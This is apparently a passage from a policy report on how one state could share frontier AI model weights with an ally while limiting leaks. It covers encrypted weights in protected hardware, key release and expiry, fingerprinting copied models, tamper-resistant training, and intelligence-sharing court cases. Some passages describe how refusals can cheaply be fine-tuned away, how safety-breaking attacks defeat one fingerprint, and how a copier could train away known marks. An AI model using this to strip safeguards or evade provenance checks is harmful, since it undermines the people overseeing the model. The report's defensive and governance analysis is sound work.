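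More recent scores suggest that open models are still well behind. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index, another combined measure of ability, with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi said its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3. This index uses a different scale, so the gap of nearly 12 points can't be converted into months from these two scores alone.

General scores may also understate what B would lose. The strongest open models on that index came from Chinese companies, and B might not trust them with government work even on its own computers. A's model might also have cyber defence skills that its general score does not reflect. But another ally with a frontier model might be glad to replace A as the supplier.

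The lag affects both the damage from a leak and the penalty for it. If open models are only three months behind, refusal is a weak threat, but the leaked model also gives C an advantage for only about three months. If they are a year behind, both the damage and the penalty are greater, so the threat is strongest roughly when A needs it most. The match is imperfect because a dangerous model does not become safe when a better one appears. For example, a model that can find flaws in the software of old power stations remains dangerous until engineers fix those flaws.

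### Finding out, and carrying out the threat

A cannot penalise a breach it never learns of. If C runs its copy on its own computers and says nothing, A may have no sign of it. Later technical measures might help A recognise a copied model, but cannot guarantee it. A must also work out who was responsible. If five allies received the same weights and a copy appears on the internet, A could punish all five, four of them unfairly, or none if A cannot tell which one leaked it.

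A might also fail to carry out its threat. Israel and Britain both restored or kept most of their cooperation in May 2017 because they had other interests in it. A would have similar reasons to forgive B, particularly if the two countries were using the model to defend connected power grids. B would know this, and a threat to end all cooperation over any breach would therefore not be very believable. A series of smaller penalties, agreed in advance, would be more credible:

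| What B does | What A may do |
|---|---|
| Fails to record a copy, or sends its annual register late | Delay the next version until B corrects the register |
| Gives C accounts without consent | Require B to close them, and withhold the next version until A and B have reviewed how it happened |
| Loses the weights to a thief, but tells A within 24 hours | Withhold new weights until B has fixed the weakness; continue hosted access |
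| Discovers a theft and conceals it | Withhold new weights for three years; continue hosted access only for agreed essential services |
| Deliberately gives the weights to C | Permanently stop supplying weights, and suspend other hosted access for three years |

The first two breaches give A some warning before it loses a model. For example, if B repeatedly forgets to record copies at its approved sites, A can stop supplying new weights before one of the copies goes missing.

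The penalty for a theft is much lighter if B reports it, because A often would not find out otherwise. If B expected the same penalty either way, it would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Early notice would let A look for the stolen copy and warn the companies whose software the thief might attack.

An intelligence service that doesn't trust a partner to keep a report secret usually has to send a vaguer version or nothing. With hosted access, A can let B's hospitals keep using the latest model without giving B another copy to pass on. A is therefore more likely to carry out its threat to withhold weights, because doing so need not mean abandoning B.

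A can also tell its other partners that B gave away a model. This would reveal little, whereas an intelligence service often has to keep quiet about a breach to protect its source. Other suppliers might then refuse B their models too, which would leave B with worse substitutes for A's.

C may also want A's future models, so A should announce in advance that any state caught accepting weights without A's consent will lose access to later models. A deliberate transfer would then put both B's and C's access at risk, and C might turn down the copy even if B offered it. The warning would have little effect on a state that A already refuses to supply, such as a hostile power that buys the weights from one of B's engineers.

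## Technical means of holding a recipient to the rule

Most terms state A might ask state B to accept depend on B's honesty. If B copies the weights to an unlisted computer, its register of copies will still look complete. Software and hardware can let A rely less on B's word. But a method that makes a breach harder may not reveal one, and even when A detects a breach, it may not have evidence it can show to B's ambassador.

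### Weights that run only in protected hardware

The most ambitious method lets B store and run the model without being able to read its weights. A encrypts the weights, and B's computers get the key only while running software A has approved.

For this, B needs processors with a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the machine's own administrators cannot read. The processor can also sign a report of the software loaded there, a process called attestation. The chip maker NVIDIA claims a developer can use this method to keep "exclusive control of model weights" on a customer's premises.

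The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and Mithril Security, a start-up, demonstrated how a "custodian" could lease a model to a "borrower" it did not trust with the weights. The custodian could measure the borrower's use and switch the model off. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) imagined the United States leasing models to allies in this way, but conceded that the demonstration was not ready for real use, partly because it ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

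Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with and without confidential computing on a machine with eight recent AI chips. It slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent and the running of a well-configured model by about 1 to 3 per cent. Poor configuration could slow the running of a model by 30 or 40 per cent. They did not test whether the protection was secure. According to NVIDIA's sales page *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI already use confidential computing to protect weights on business customers' premises.

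### One key release

Suppose B's defence ministry starts A's model on a Monday morning at a site on the approved list. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a procedure for companies that the two governments could follow:

1. In advance, A encrypts the weights and builds the software that will run them. It also computes a hash of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. A gives the key server the key, the approved hash and a list of acceptable hardware.
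2. B copies the encrypted weights to its computers and starts A's software in protected memory.
3. A checking program, the verifier, sends B's computers a random number it has never used before.
4. B's processor and AI chips return signed reports that contain this number and the hashes of the software they have loaded. Because the number is new, B cannot send an old report again.
5. The verifier compares the reports with A's approved values.
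6. If everything matches, the key server sends the key through an encrypted channel into the protected memory.
7. The software decrypts the weights there and starts to answer B's requests.

B's technicians can see the encrypted file but not the key or the weights. If one of them changes A's software to save the decrypted weights to disk, the hash no longer matches and the key server withholds the key. If B sends the encrypted file to state C, C cannot use it unless the server also approves C's computers.

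The same check prevents unauthorised fine-tuning, because B can't alter weights it can't read. To let B fine-tune the model on B's own files, A can approve a second program that trains the model inside protected memory and saves the result only in encrypted form. A then keeps control of the derived model, and the two don't have to argue over how much of it is B's work.

B cannot update the software alone. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, any change to the drivers, the operating system or the program that runs the model changes the measurements, so someone must approve the new version before the keys work again. If B discovered a security flaw on a Friday night, it might have to wait for A before installing the repair. A should therefore commit to a deadline for approving urgent repairs.

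### Expiry and withdrawal

A can withdraw the model by disabling the key. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the expected result is that the model fails to decrypt when it next starts. But a copy that is already running has the decrypted weights in memory, so B might keep it running for months by not restarting it.

A can close this gap by writing a time limit into the approved software. The program could request a new licence every week and erase the weights from memory if it does not receive one. B could not remove the time limit without changing the hash.

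The limit could also depend on use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes licences that allow a chip to do a fixed amount of work, after which the chip stops until it receives a new licence. A could apply the same idea to a model. If B's staff use 200 million tokens a day, a licence for 6 billion tokens lasts 30 days. In a crisis they might use four times as many and run out in about a week, so B would need a reserve. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that an expired licence could slow a chip down instead of stopping it, which would give B some warning.

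NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires whoever disables a key in an emergency to record who did it, why, what it affected and how service can resume. A could send B the same record to give its reasons for a suspension in writing.

Expiry also makes it less important for A to witness the destruction of B's copies. Without the key, an encrypted file on a forgotten backup drive is useless, unless someone has extracted the key or the decrypted weights.

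### When the recipient owns the building

Extraction is the main danger. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the method does not protect against physical attack, side channels (leaks through timing, for example) or a dishonest key administrator. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also warns that these environments are not designed to withstand physical attack, so a model's owner has to assess the site's physical security separately.

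Protected hardware is hardest to secure against a state that physically possesses it. A company that rents computers in a commercial data centre can reasonably hope that guards will keep attackers away from them, but B would employ the guards and could have its best laboratories work on the machines for years. B would need to succeed only once, because the decrypted weights would then run on any suitable computer and A could no longer withdraw them. Protected hardware is a good defence against careless officials and ordinary thieves at B's sites, but A should not rely on it to stop B's government.

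For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting weights from attackers that include the most capable states. The report requires an environment that resists physical attack, a key created and kept inside it, and audited software. Hardware whose maker excludes physical attack from its guarantee does not meet the first requirement. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a sealed enclosure that permanently disables the chip if someone tampers with it. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of the same proposal, says that early versions may have to compromise on security.

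Both governments also have to trust the chip maker. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem with using it for AI governance. A signed report proves that a chip with the maker's key produced it, but not that the chip has no hidden flaw. If A were France and B were Poland, both might be relying on American companies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers ways around this, such as examining existing designs together, developing a new one jointly, or using several designs so that nobody has to trust only one.

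Even perfect hardware would not identify who was using the model. B could give accounts to C's officials, or collect the model's answers to train another model. IETF's *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet standard, warns that protecting the weights file is not enough, because repeated detailed outputs can be valuable too. A could build a daily limit on each account into the approved software, but B would still decide who got an account.

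### Recognising A's model elsewhere

If C announces a new national model and A suspects that it was derived from B's copy, A could test whether it was. As *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) explains, the tester normally has the entire original model and needs a "fingerprint" that survives modification but does not appear in unrelated models.

Some methods look for similarities that already exist between models. *Stemma* (2026) selects 40 revealing questions for each original model from a pool of 3,000 exam questions, and uses a suspect model's answers to judge whether the two are related. Its test set has 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related through fine-tuning, merging, compression, distillation or similar steps. One of its measures is the share of related pairs that a method detects when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated pairs.

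A 1 per cent error rate is too high for a wide search. If A tested 1,000 models and two of them came from its own, it would expect about ten false accusations and at most two correct ones. A positive result would be right about one time in six. A second test would help, but models trained on similar data may falsely test positive on both. A positive result is more persuasive if A already has another reason to suspect C.

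A merged model is harder to trace because it has several sources. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore produces a list of likely sources and controls how often the list is wrong. In one experiment with 50 candidates, two of them related, the method had 96 per cent coverage and named 2.1 models on average. If coverage means that the list included both related models, the method named an unrelated one in roughly one trial out of six.

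*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal pattern that appears when it refuses a harmful request. In tests on 76 derived models, the method identified the originals with high accuracy. The pattern survived fine-tuning, compression, add-on files and merging, but was vulnerable to attacks that broke the model's safety training. This weakness matters because a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests is among those A would most want to trace.

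A could instead insert a fingerprint before it hands over the weights. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) does this by training a model to show a hidden mark only when it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as school mathematics or medicine. The researchers tested each version with 100 questions on its subject and 100 unrelated ones, and reported reliable detection with very few false alarms. With a sample this small, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3 per cent even if none occurred in the test. But A could ask a suspect model several hundred questions, so an occasional false alarm would not matter much. It is less certain that a mark tested on a model with 3 billion weights would work as well in a frontier model.

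Inserted marks would help trace a leak when several allies have the same model. If A gave each of five allies a differently marked version and one appeared on the internet, the mark would show whose copy it was, but not whether that ally had given it away or had it stolen. The accused ally could also say that A had leaked the copy, since A made it. A could weaken this defence by giving a neutral government a sealed list of the marks in advance and deleting its own marked versions, although nobody could confirm the deletion.

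Fingerprints do not stop a transfer, and A can use them to detect one only if it can query the suspect model or examine its weights. A may never be able to do either if C uses the model on a closed military network. If A can test the model, it gets evidence that B can check without learning the name of a spy. A should put several fingerprints in each copy and reveal only one in a complaint, because C could try to train away any fingerprint it knew about.

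### Weights that resist further training

Developers have also tried to train models so that later fine-tuning cannot easily restore dangerous abilities or remove refusals. If this worked, B could hold the weights on ordinary computers and still be unable to make some of the changes A feared.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that well-known defences against fine-tuning remain brittle. They are also hard to compare, because their developers have used different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) is meant to fix this with a common set of tests, covering nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some of which have added defences.

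*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may only delay an attacker by minutes and cost them tens of dollars. The most resistant models described earlier, which were trained without texts on dangerous biology, withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, that is about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or nine hours on one H100 processor at 40 per cent of full speed. The same training on a model with a trillion weights would take about 1,250 processor-hours, which any government could afford.

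Resistance might stop an official from removing a refusal by accident, or discourage a small criminal group. It does not help A detect that someone has altered the model, or give A evidence for a complaint. It may also obstruct B's legitimate work of teaching the model B's own language and procedures.

A should at least test the weights against hostile fine-tuning before handing them over, to get some idea of what B or a thief could do with the model. The same review names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported such a test before release.

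### Counting keys and inspecting sites

A register of copies is more useful if it identifies each version exactly. Sharif has drafted an internet standard under which a developer signs a hash of a model's weights and can sign a further record linking a compressed version to its original. Inspectors who found an unknown file at B's site could hash it and check whether it matched an entry. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so A would need a different test to tell whether an altered copy was derived from a registered model.

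If the weights are encrypted, how often someone requests the key matters more than how many copies B has. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* describes a log that records, for every request, the identity of the protected machine, the software version, the time, the decision and the reason for any refusal. A and B could each keep a copy, which would serve as an automatic register of every time the model is started.

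This log could also provide the best evidence for a diplomatic complaint. Suppose C obtains the encrypted file and tries to start it on its own computers. The key server refuses, but it logs a report signed by an AI chip that A never approved, and the manufacturer may know who bought that chip. Without revealing a secret source, A could show B the report as strong evidence that someone outside the approved sites had tried to use the model. B could still blame a thief, but it would have to explain why it had not reported the theft.

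*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checks on declared computing from searches for undeclared computing. Staff at a declared site are less likely to break the rules if they know someone may check. Inspectors could repeat a sample of B's recorded work to see whether the approved model produced it. If the answers did not match, B might have run an altered version. Inspectors could also compare the site's electricity use with the work B had declared.

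Searches for undeclared sites are less promising. The verification literature mostly covers large-scale computing, especially data centres that train frontier models. The rack of processors that runs a finished model is much easier to hide, so A would probably have to rely on a whistleblower or spying. Spying on B could damage the alliance more than the breach did, and might produce evidence that A could not use openly.

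### The recipient's objection to a remote key

If B uses the model to defend its power grid and A controls the key, B's defence depends on A and on whoever governs A next. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, says that the Commerce Department lifted the June controls but can still withdraw foreign access to American models whenever it chooses. In the same report, Omran Sharaf, an official in the United Arab Emirates, says that trusted partners should help set such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

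The model could also stop when neither party wants it to, for example if an attack cut the cable between B and the key server just when B needed the model most. Verifying the chips may also involve their makers. Intel's checking service can pass an AI chip's report to NVIDIA's service, and NVIDIA's terms allow the company to collect the customer's network address and the chip's identity. A foreign company might therefore learn where and when B's defence ministry started the model.

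The key server could also be at B's site. NVIDIA's published design puts it at the customer's site, and Intel's documentation describes a local verifier for the AI chips. If B hosted both, it could restart the model without a connection abroad. But A would then have to trust another machine in B's building, unless A's own staff guarded it.

Couriers can also deliver keys and weights by hand. *The classified frontier* (2026), a blog post, reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked briefcases in May 2025, because the supercomputer there had no outside connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests delivering time-limited licences for chips on physical media. A courier from A could similarly bring B new keys every few months.

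A can use the keys to guarantee B notice before a cutoff. If each key is valid for *L* days and A replaces it every *r* days, B has at least *L* − *r* days of use left at any time. With keys that last 180 days and a replacement every week, B would keep access for at least 173 days after A decided to cut it off. But B could also go on using the model for up to 180 days after a breach. A and B could agree on long-lasting keys for a few installations that B cannot do without, such as those that protect hospitals and the power grid, and two-week keys for the rest.

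Another option is to divide the key among several governments. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer chooses a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. A receives the value at *x* = 1, which is 10. B receives the value at *x* = 2, which is 13, and state D, which both trust, receives the value at *x* = 3, which is 16. Any two of them can work out the line and find its value at *x* = 0, which is the key. One government alone cannot, because a line through its single point could have any value at *x* = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and slightly different arithmetic. The protected software should combine the shares, so that no government sees the whole key.

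With this arrangement, A can't cut B off unless D agrees, and B can't run the model without help from A or D. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar division of power over who may start a frontier training run. After a breach, A would have to convince D before it could stop B, so the signed logs would be very important. But B and D could agree to keep using the model against A's wishes, so A should choose a party that would lose something if the model spread to serve as D.

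B also has to be sure that A has not hidden a second switch in the software. NVIDIA's guarantees do not cover malicious software that the model's provider has put in the approved package. B should insist on reading the source code and building the program itself, to check that it gets the same hash as A.

### Compared with hosted access

Protected hardware gives B some of what it wants from a transfer of weights, and lets A keep some of the control it would have under hosted access. The methods compare with ordinary hosted access as follows:

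| Method | Does it prevent a breach? | Does it reveal one? | Is there evidence for a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights in protected hardware | Usually, unless B's government attacks the hardware | It records attempts to get the key | Strong if an unapproved chip asks for the key; none if B secretly extracts the weights |
| Fingerprints and tests of descent | No | Only if A can test the suspect model | Good on where the model came from, weaker on who passed it on |
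| Weights that resist training | Only for a short time | No | None |
| Registers and inspection | Sometimes, at listed sites | At listed sites | Good for listed sites, poor elsewhere |
| Hosted access | Yes for the weights; not for shared accounts or distillation | A's records may show unusual use | Good, if B accepts A's records |

For A, hosted access is plainly safer. B's main objections to it are still that A might read its secrets or cut it off.

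Protected hardware can partly answer the first objection, because it can hide B's requests from A as well as A's weights from B. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service designed so that neither Cohere nor the owner of the computers can read a customer's requests while the model is processing them. But if A houses the machines, B has to trust A not to attack the hardware physically. The state that doesn't house the machines has its secrets at greater risk in either arrangement.

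Hiding B's requests would also stop A from reading them for signs of misuse. Gloria Z suggests putting safety filters, access controls and logging inside the protected system, so that every request must pass through them without a person reading it. A could then receive monthly totals of risky requests, as proposed in the deployment clause, and B could inspect the filters' code.

The second objection is harder to answer. With long-lived keys and a local key server, B can keep running the model for a while during a dispute with A or after a cable breaks, but a hosted service stops as soon as A or an attacker cuts the connection. B might reasonably accept hosted access for translation and office work, and ask for local machines only for services it needs in a war.

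A could keep control of these machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a small number of monitored locations, secured even against insiders, as the most promising way to watch all use of a model. A could run one such site on B's territory with its own guards and technicians, much as Britain used its own units to deliver Ultra. The service would keep working if the cables abroad failed, and B's engineers would not possess the hardware. B could still seize the site by force, so A's staff would need a way to erase the keys and the decrypted weights quickly.

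## Courts, parliaments and safety testers as third parties

Most of the safeguards described so far help state A check what state B does with a shared model. B also has its own people who check on its government, including judges, members of parliament and, in some countries, officials who test AI models for dangerous faults. If the third-party rule covers these people, A can decide what they see.

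### Binyam Mohamed and the seven paragraphs

Pakistani officials arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, in Karachi in April 2002. An officer of MI5, the British security service, questioned him there, and American officials told the British how they were treating him. The United States later held him at Guantánamo Bay, and he said that interrogators had tortured him before he got there. When American prosecutors brought charges in 2008, his lawyers asked the High Court in London to order the Foreign Secretary to hand over documents that might show his confessions were unreliable.

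The High Court ruled for him that August. At the government's request, the published judgment left out seven short paragraphs that summarised the American reports. The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, argued that publishing them would break the "control principle", the British name for originator control, and that the United States might then share less intelligence. The High Court accepted this at first but ruled in October 2009 that the paragraphs should be published, and Miliband appealed.

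All three appeal judges agreed that the public should see the paragraphs, according to the Court of Appeal's *Summary of the judgments given on 10 February 2010* (2010). A court decides for itself whether a government's claim of serious damage to national security justifies cutting passages from the court's reasons, according to a law report excerpted in Inner Temple Library's *Regina (Binyam Mohamed) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2010). The judges treated the control principle as a strong argument for secrecy but not as a binding rule of law, and they weighed it against open justice and the public interest in evidence of official wrongdoing.

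There was also little secrecy left to protect. An American judge had already published a ruling that accepted Mohamed's account of his treatment. The seven paragraphs described sleep deprivation, shackling and threats, but did not identify any agent or secret method.

The government lost the case but claimed that the judgment upheld the control principle. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed judges rule* (2010), it accepted publication "in the light of disclosures in the US court". An English court can overrule the originator, but the ruling is a narrow precedent because the originator's own courts had already revealed most of the secret.

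### The Justice and Security Act 2013

Parliament then made similar cases much harder to bring. Mohamed's lawyers had relied on an old power of the English courts to order disclosure from someone involved, even innocently, in another person's wrongdoing. The Justice and Security Act 2013 stops courts from using that power to obtain information that an intelligence service holds or has supplied.

The Act also allows closed hearings in civil cases. A judge can read a CIA report and take it into account, but the claimant, who is suing the government, has to leave the room. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argues on the claimant's behalf, but usually may not discuss the secret evidence with them. In effect, the judge counts as part of the recipient and the claimant as a third party.

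Parliament's access is weaker. The Act lets a minister withhold information from the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the British services. The minister can do this if the information came from a foreign government that does not consent to disclosure and the minister thinks national security requires secrecy. The minister may still decide to disclose it, but doing so without consent would risk the reaction from allies that the Act was meant to prevent. *Surveillance by intelligence services* therefore slightly overstates the British restriction when it lists Britain with Spain and France as countries whose laws deny parliamentary committees classified information from foreign services.

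### The American search terms

The description of the rule as a prohibition that consent can lift comes from a German case of 2016, which began with a joint surveillance project. The German foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched internet traffic for "selectors", such as e-mail addresses, that the NSA supplied. In 2013 the press reported that the surveillance had affected Germans and offices of the European Union. The Bundestag, the German parliament, set up an inquiry in March 2014 and asked for the lists of selectors.

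The German government asked for American consent and did not get it. The United States said that the committee was a third party and that the lists had been for intelligence work only. Two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, sued.

In its *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the committee had a right in principle to see the lists. It also said that the confidentiality agreement with the United States could not by itself override that right, because such agreements rank below the German constitution. But the constitution also makes the government responsible for foreign policy and security, so the government could refuse if disclosure would seriously damage the German services' ability to cooperate with others.

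The judges accepted the government's prediction of damage after only a limited review. The United States had already taken some steps over the dispute and had announced further consequences if the committee got the NSA selector lists. Even a temporary loss of information could leave an unacceptable gap in security, according to the court's press release, *In the particular case of NSA selector lists* (2016).

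The court also took into account that the committee had received some information about the lists. The government had proposed that a trusted expert examine them, and the committee had agreed and written questions for him. His report described the types of selector, how many the BND had rejected, and the kinds of target, which included German embassies and members of European governments. The court held that the expert's examination did not satisfy the committee's right to the lists but did prevent a complete gap in oversight. It considered the names of individual targets to be mainly of "general and political interest".

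This last step is hard to accept because the committee was investigating whether German officials had helped the NSA spy on people they should have protected, and names would have been good evidence of that. DW reports that the opposition criticised the expert, a former judge, for knowing relatively little about digital search terms. A newspaper also alleged that he had taken legal arguments directly from the BND. Without the lists, the committee could not easily check his work.

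In *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG*, the German lawyers von Achenbach and Nešković (2016) accused the court of diminishing parliament. The court's reasoning also rewards intelligence suppliers for making threats, because the German government's constitutional case for secrecy grew stronger the more damage the United States threatened to do to cooperation.

### The judgment of 2020

Four years later, another panel of the same court took a different approach to a different kind of overseer. Reporters Without Borders and several journalists had challenged a December 2016 law that gave the BND wide powers to monitor foreigners' communications abroad. Their lawyers at GFF objected in *BND Act on worldwide mass surveillance* that the law allowed surveillance without specific grounds for suspicion.

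The court held that German basic rights bind the BND even when it monitors foreigners in other countries, and that the law violated those rights (*In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service's powers to conduct surveillance*, 2020). It required a new law to give overseers their own budget, independence in choosing staff and all the powers necessary to check the BND. Germany also had to ensure that "oversight is not obstructed by the third party rule" (*Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020*, 2020).

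The two rulings can be reconciled because they concerned different kinds of overseer. The 2016 ruling dealt with politicians on a temporary inquiry, some of whom wanted to expose the government, while the 2020 ruling set out the design of a permanent, court-like body with strict duties of secrecy. The court expected Germany to organise that body and word its own agreements with foreign services so that the overseers would no longer count as third parties.

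The judges left the old surveillance law in force until the end of 2021 to give the legislature time to replace it (Verfassungsblog, *Rights reaching beyond Borders*, 2020). The replacement created an Independent Control Council, whose members include senior judges.

For a shared model, the 2020 approach is much better than the 2016 one, because B negotiates the overseers' access before it receives anything. B may also have no choice, because a government whose constitution requires full oversight cannot honestly promise A that its overseers will never see the model. Such a government should tell A this during the negotiations.

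### Roberts's argument and the services' reply

In *ORCON Creep* (2004), Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of government secrecy, argued that originator control spreads as governments build networks to share information. A police force or ministry that joins a network has to accept the network's rules, and can then no longer decide under its own disclosure law whether to release what it receives. As more of a government's knowledge comes from other governments, the share that its citizens and elected representatives have a right to see shrinks.

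If a fifth of the items a ministry uses come from abroad, and each briefing draws on five items chosen at random, about 33 per cent of briefings (0.8<sup>5</sup>) would contain nothing foreign. The ministry would need a foreign government's consent to release the other two-thirds in full, although four-fifths of the items it uses are domestic. In practice foreign items cluster in certain subjects, so the proportion needing consent would be lower overall and much higher for subjects such as terrorism.

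The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation to which most European states belong, shares this concern. In a 2015 recommendation quoted in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, it warned against giving foreign services an "effective veto" over democratic oversight. It wanted overseers to have access to all relevant information, whoever supplied it.

The services reply that partners would stop sharing, leaving overseers with less to oversee and the public less safe. The United States gave this reply some support in the German case. The evidence from Britain is mixed. After the Mohamed ruling, a White House official complained that the United States had shared the information "in confidence and with certain expectations", according to Inter Press Service. But another official expected no broad review of intelligence relations, because the two countries needed to cooperate more than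 ever. In 2012 Kenneth Clarke, then Justice Secretary, said he was sure the Americans had begun to withhold some material. He was promoting the bill that became the 2013 Act, and outsiders could not check his claim.

 

The reply is probably a stronger argument against open publication than against secret review. American congressional committees can already examine the sources and methods of their own services, so the United States can hardly object in principle to a German or British body doing the same under similar secrecy. Roberts's concern would remain, however, because overseers with full access still do little for public accountability if they cannot publish what they find.

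### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, often before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI depends on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share a model.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

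Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Mint reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Anthropic appeared to have complied, but its announcement of Mythos 5.1 said it was working with the American government to give partners abroad access as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

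An American official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws gives whoever has it first time to repair them before attackers get something similar. But allies need that time too. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two British government trials of frontier AI found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

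On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request. The Straits Times reported that neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the day after the Telegraph's report that AISI would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

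The dispute was about early access for testing, and AISI did not want to pass a model to anyone. But the American government treated an ally's safety testers as outsiders who needed its permission, much as it had treated the German committee. The request, like the order of June 2026, showed that the government could restrict a company's foreign partners without owning the model.

AISI's work since then gives some idea of what could be lost under such a restriction. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed attempt, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network had strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*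 (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the results to urge organisations to reassess their risks.

Nobody was defending the network during the test, AISI had turned off some of the network's protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI still regarded the results as a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models also ran without their usual safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have repeated the test.

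### Whether B's testers could examine the model

Under the 1961 wording, B's testing institute could have the weights, just as B's ministries could, unless A declared the institute a third party. But if A supplied the model for network defence, testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the permitted purpose.

Even with permission, the testers might not be able to do their work. They need to switch off safety filters, see how the model behaves under attack and sometimes fine-tune it to find out whether it still refuses harmful requests. If the weights run only in protected hardware, the software A has approved may allow none of this. The agreement should therefore oblige A to approve a separate test program, which B runs on an isolated computer.

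Courts and parliaments would need access for other reasons. If B's border agency used the model to decide whom to search, a traveller might sue because the model kept selecting people from one ethnic group. The judge would need the agency's records and an expert who could run the model on comparable cases, but not the weights. A parliamentary committee might want the same test results before approving money for the system.

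A model is easier to oversee than intelligence in one respect, because a tester can learn a good deal about it by asking it questions, without taking a copy away. The German committee could not check the names on the selector lists unless someone read them. If B's opposition distrusts the first expert, a second can repeat the tests on the same version of the model, which would answer part of the criticism of the German expert.

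The agreement could treat the different bodies like this:

| Body in B | What it usually needs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Records of the disputed decisions; test results; sometimes an expert's tests | Part of the recipient, with closed hearings for real secrets |
| Parliament's security committee | The agreement, permitted uses, breach reports and test results | Part of the recipient, if its members accept duties of secrecy |
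| Government testing institute | A test version without filters; sometimes access to the weights | Part of the recipient, at approved sites |
| Private testing company | Similar access for a particular task | Third party until A approves it by name |
| Journalists and the public | Published findings | Third parties |

A may worry that each extra body makes a leak more likely. It can reduce this risk by requiring clearances and keeping the weights at B's approved sites, where overseers would use them. In a recent private-sector example, OpenAI announced agreements in November 2026 to give four outside testing organisations "deep access" to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on their task, the testers may see unreleased models, source code and training data.

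Once B has accepted the model, A should not be able to remove a body from those that count as part of the recipient. Otherwise A could wait for an embarrassing inquiry and then declare the investigators third parties. If A stops trusting an overseer, it can raise the matter before supplying the next version.

B's government might also use A as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. *Surveillance by intelligence services* reports that services use the third-party rule to withhold information about international cooperation from overseers. When a document needs A's consent, B should therefore have to request it and show A's answer to the overseer, including the reasons for any refusal. This follows the German court's view that a recipient must make reasonable efforts to obtain consent.

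### Publishing what the testers find

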